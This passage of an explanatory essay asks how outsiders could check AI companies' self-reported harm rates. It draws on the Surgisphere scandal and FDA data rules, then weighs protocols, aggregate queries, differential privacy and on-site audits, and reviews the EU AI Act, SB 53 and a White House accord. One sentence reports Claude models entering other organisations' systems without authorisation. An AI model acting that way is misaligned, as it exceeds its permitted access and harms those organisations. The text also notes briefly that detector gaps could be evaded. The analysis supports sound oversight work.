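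Data can produce a plausible result without being genuine. RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, later found that 27.0 per cent of patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25.0 per cent of those given usual care (rate ratio 1.09, confidence interval 0.97 to 1.23). So the Lancet paper's conclusion that the drug didn't help hospital patients was right, but its estimate of harm was well above RECOVERY's interval.

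Surgisphere's critics never saw its data, but they caught the error in its count of Australian deaths because governments were publishing Covid deaths every day. Outsiders can similarly check Waymo's crash reports against police and insurance records. No government counts the conversations in which a chatbot encourages a delusion, so if a company published half the true rate, outsiders would have no official total to check it against.

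### FDA's change on patient-level data

Patient-level data have a separate row for each patient, so others can repeat the analysis or try a different one. On 15 December 2025, the FDA announced that it would no longer always require companies to submit identifiable patient-level data when they use real-world evidence in certain device applications. It said it would consider a similar change for drugs.

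FDA's reason was that the requirement made most large databases impractical to use. It said that applications for only 35 drugs, biological products or vaccines had included real-world evidence since 2016. More than 250 device authorisations had included it, but the rate had levelled off. Fox Business' *FDA rolls back 'red tape'* reports that FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, gave a lower figure for drugs, 12 in 14 years, though the two counts may use different definitions. Walker's *FDA finalizes long-awaited guidance on using real-world evidence for medical device decisions* notes that privacy and consent rules are a further obstacle, particularly for data from outside the US.

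Makary also told Fox that companies could now submit "whatever real-world data you want". The device guidance that FDA issued three days after the announcement is more cautious. Under the guidance, a company should still try to get participant-level data. If it can't, it should identify who has access, consider whether that organisation could send the data straight to FDA, and describe whether and how the lack of such data affects the evidence. FDA warns that uncertainty may arise when it can't examine the methods behind a data source.

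If a hospital removes names and addresses but keeps one row per patient, FDA can still rerun the analysis, which it can't do with only totals. The announcement was mainly about identifiable data, but the guidance also allows for sources that release only totals.

The main argument against the change is FDA's own earlier position. According to *FDA Removes a Major Barrier to Using Real-World Evidence in Regulatory Reviews*, by the consultancy The FDA Group, FDA had long considered such detailed data essential for independently validating an analysis. Correcting the selinexor comparison, for example, required each patient's dates and blood test results, which a summary table wouldn't have contained.

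It is also awkward to rely on the applicant to explain what difference the missing rows make, because the applicant wants the product approved and may not have seen the rows either.

FDA can reject an application that leaves too much doubt, and a company that lies to it risks prosecution. A journal has much weaker powers. In an FDA application, Surgisphere could have named itself as the holder of the data, but FDA could then have asked it for the records, and a refusal would have counted against the application.

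### Conflicts of interest in published safety figures

A chatbot company that publishes a harm rate is reporting on its own product, whereas Surgisphere did not make hydroxychloroquine, the drug its data were used to assess. The chatbot company also stores the conversations, defines harm, builds the detector and decides whether to release the result.

An AI company's figures can mislead even if no one falsifies a record. Suppose a company tracks 20 kinds of harm, none of which has become more or less common since last year, and each measured change has a standard error of 10 per cent. By chance, about ten of the rates will seem to have fallen, by an average of 8 per cent. If the company publishes only those ten, every number will be an honest measurement, but readers will think those harms have become less common when they haven't.

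Companies do publish findings that lead to unwelcome questions, such as OpenAI's figures on suicidal users and Anthropic's study of disempowerment. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has also disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents. These disclosures are evidence of good faith, but outsiders cannot know what else the companies found.

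### Why companies don't hand over their logs

Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of data and incident information as a problem common to every kind of AI monitoring. Some of the reasons are commercial, but others would remain even if a company wanted to share everything.

The first is privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. The EU's data protection law gives health information special protection and allows its use in research only with safeguards. Deleting names isn't enough to make users anonymous. A user might mention living in a town of 50,000 people, doing a job that one resident in 1,000 does, and having a birthday that day. About 50 people in the town have that job, and the chance that any of the other 49 shares the user's birthday is only 13 per cent. Someone who knows the town could probably work out who the user is.

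A developer's contract with a business customer, such as a law firm or hospital, may also require it to keep the customer's conversations confidential or not store them at all. Logs are a security risk because they can contain passwords, unpublished code and jailbreaks that still work, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. An outsider who learns what the detectors miss could evade them.

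AI companies have serious reasons for not publishing their logs, and these closely resemble the reasons Surgisphere gave for withholding its data. An outsider who hears "our client agreements don't allow it" can't tell whether the company is protecting its customers or hiding something. A better approach would be to arrange checks that don't require the company to publish its logs.

### Checks that keep the logs private

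| Option | What outsiders see | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published protocol | The definitions and planned analysis | That the data are genuine and the company followed the plan |
| Aggregate queries | Totals that answer their own questions | That the stored records are genuine and complete |
| Third-party analysis | A copy of the records, usually without identifying details | That the company copied everything relevant |
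| Audit on company premises | The original records and the systems that collect them | That the auditor is competent and independent |

A **published protocol** takes little work and reveals nobody's conversations. If a company listed 20 rates in its protocol and then reported only ten, readers could easily see the omission. A protocol alone would not have helped in the Surgisphere case.

With **aggregate queries**, an outsider writes the question and the company returns only totals. In FDA's Sentinel system, which works similarly, insurers keep their own records, run FDA's programs on them and mostly send back summaries. But an AI company would be answering questions about its own product, whereas the insurers don't make the drugs being investigated.

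Totals can also reveal information about individuals. If someone asks how many users in a town showed signs of psychosis, then asks again with the town's only dentist left out, the difference between the answers reveals whether the dentist did. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer, so that including or removing one person's data changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^*ε*. A smaller *ε* means more privacy. For a simple count, one standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/*ε*. At *ε* = 0.5, the factor is 1.65 and the standard deviation is 2.8. Noise of that size hardly matters if the true count is 1,000, but a count of 4 could easily come back as 1 or 7. The method therefore suits common behaviour such as flattery much better than the rarest harms. Each further question about the same people also weakens the protection.

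In a **third-party analysis**, outside researchers work with the records directly, so they can try other definitions and look for errors that the company missed. But the company still prepares their copy of the records, and they may not notice if it leaves out business customers or deleted conversations.

An **audit on company premises** is the only one of the four that examines the data at their source. The auditor can read conversations on the company's computers and take away only the results. The auditor, not the company, should draw the sample. An auditor could also test the logs for gaps by holding 300 ordinary conversations through accounts not disclosed to the company, then looking for them in storage. If all 300 are there, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent for the share of missing conversations, at least for that kind of account. Surgisphere's reviewers planned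 to work on their own servers, but visiting Surgisphere's and calling a few hospitals might have shown whether the data were genuine.

### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

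Both articles were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules that define high-risk systems and govern their design, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The monitoring and reporting duties depend on that definition, so they will have little practical effect until those rules apply. Even then, they will not cover most conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

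Articles 72 and 73 don't give the public or researchers access to a company's records. Article 21 lets a national authority request the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, to the extent that the provider controls them. Those logs record events to help trace faults and may not include everything a user wrote.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary. The law protects employees who report dangers, so an insider could alert the state to misleading figures. But it requires no outside audit and gives nobody a right to inspect user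 logs. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, agreed to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their internal controls work. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board. On 3 December the companies set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for the controls in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

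| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who gains access to underlying records |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Little practical effect until December 2027 | Nobody under these articles; national authorities can request some logs under Article 21 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody |
| White House accord | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Possibly the auditors, depending on their contracts |

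The last entry is uncertain because the accord doesn't define the audit in any detail. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open.

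The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether controls work, but the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the internal team and the auditor will "monitor model safety". An auditor could confirm that a company runs a detector every day and that staff respond to its alerts without measuring how many real cases the detector misses. Surgisphere also had an ISO audit report, which was among the documents the reviewers never received in full.

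The six companies could settle much of this in the contracts they sign this month. A contract could let the auditor draw its own sample of conversations, measure each detector's sensitivity and specificity, and publish a summary that the company can't edit. Without that summary, the findings may not reach anyone beyond the board.
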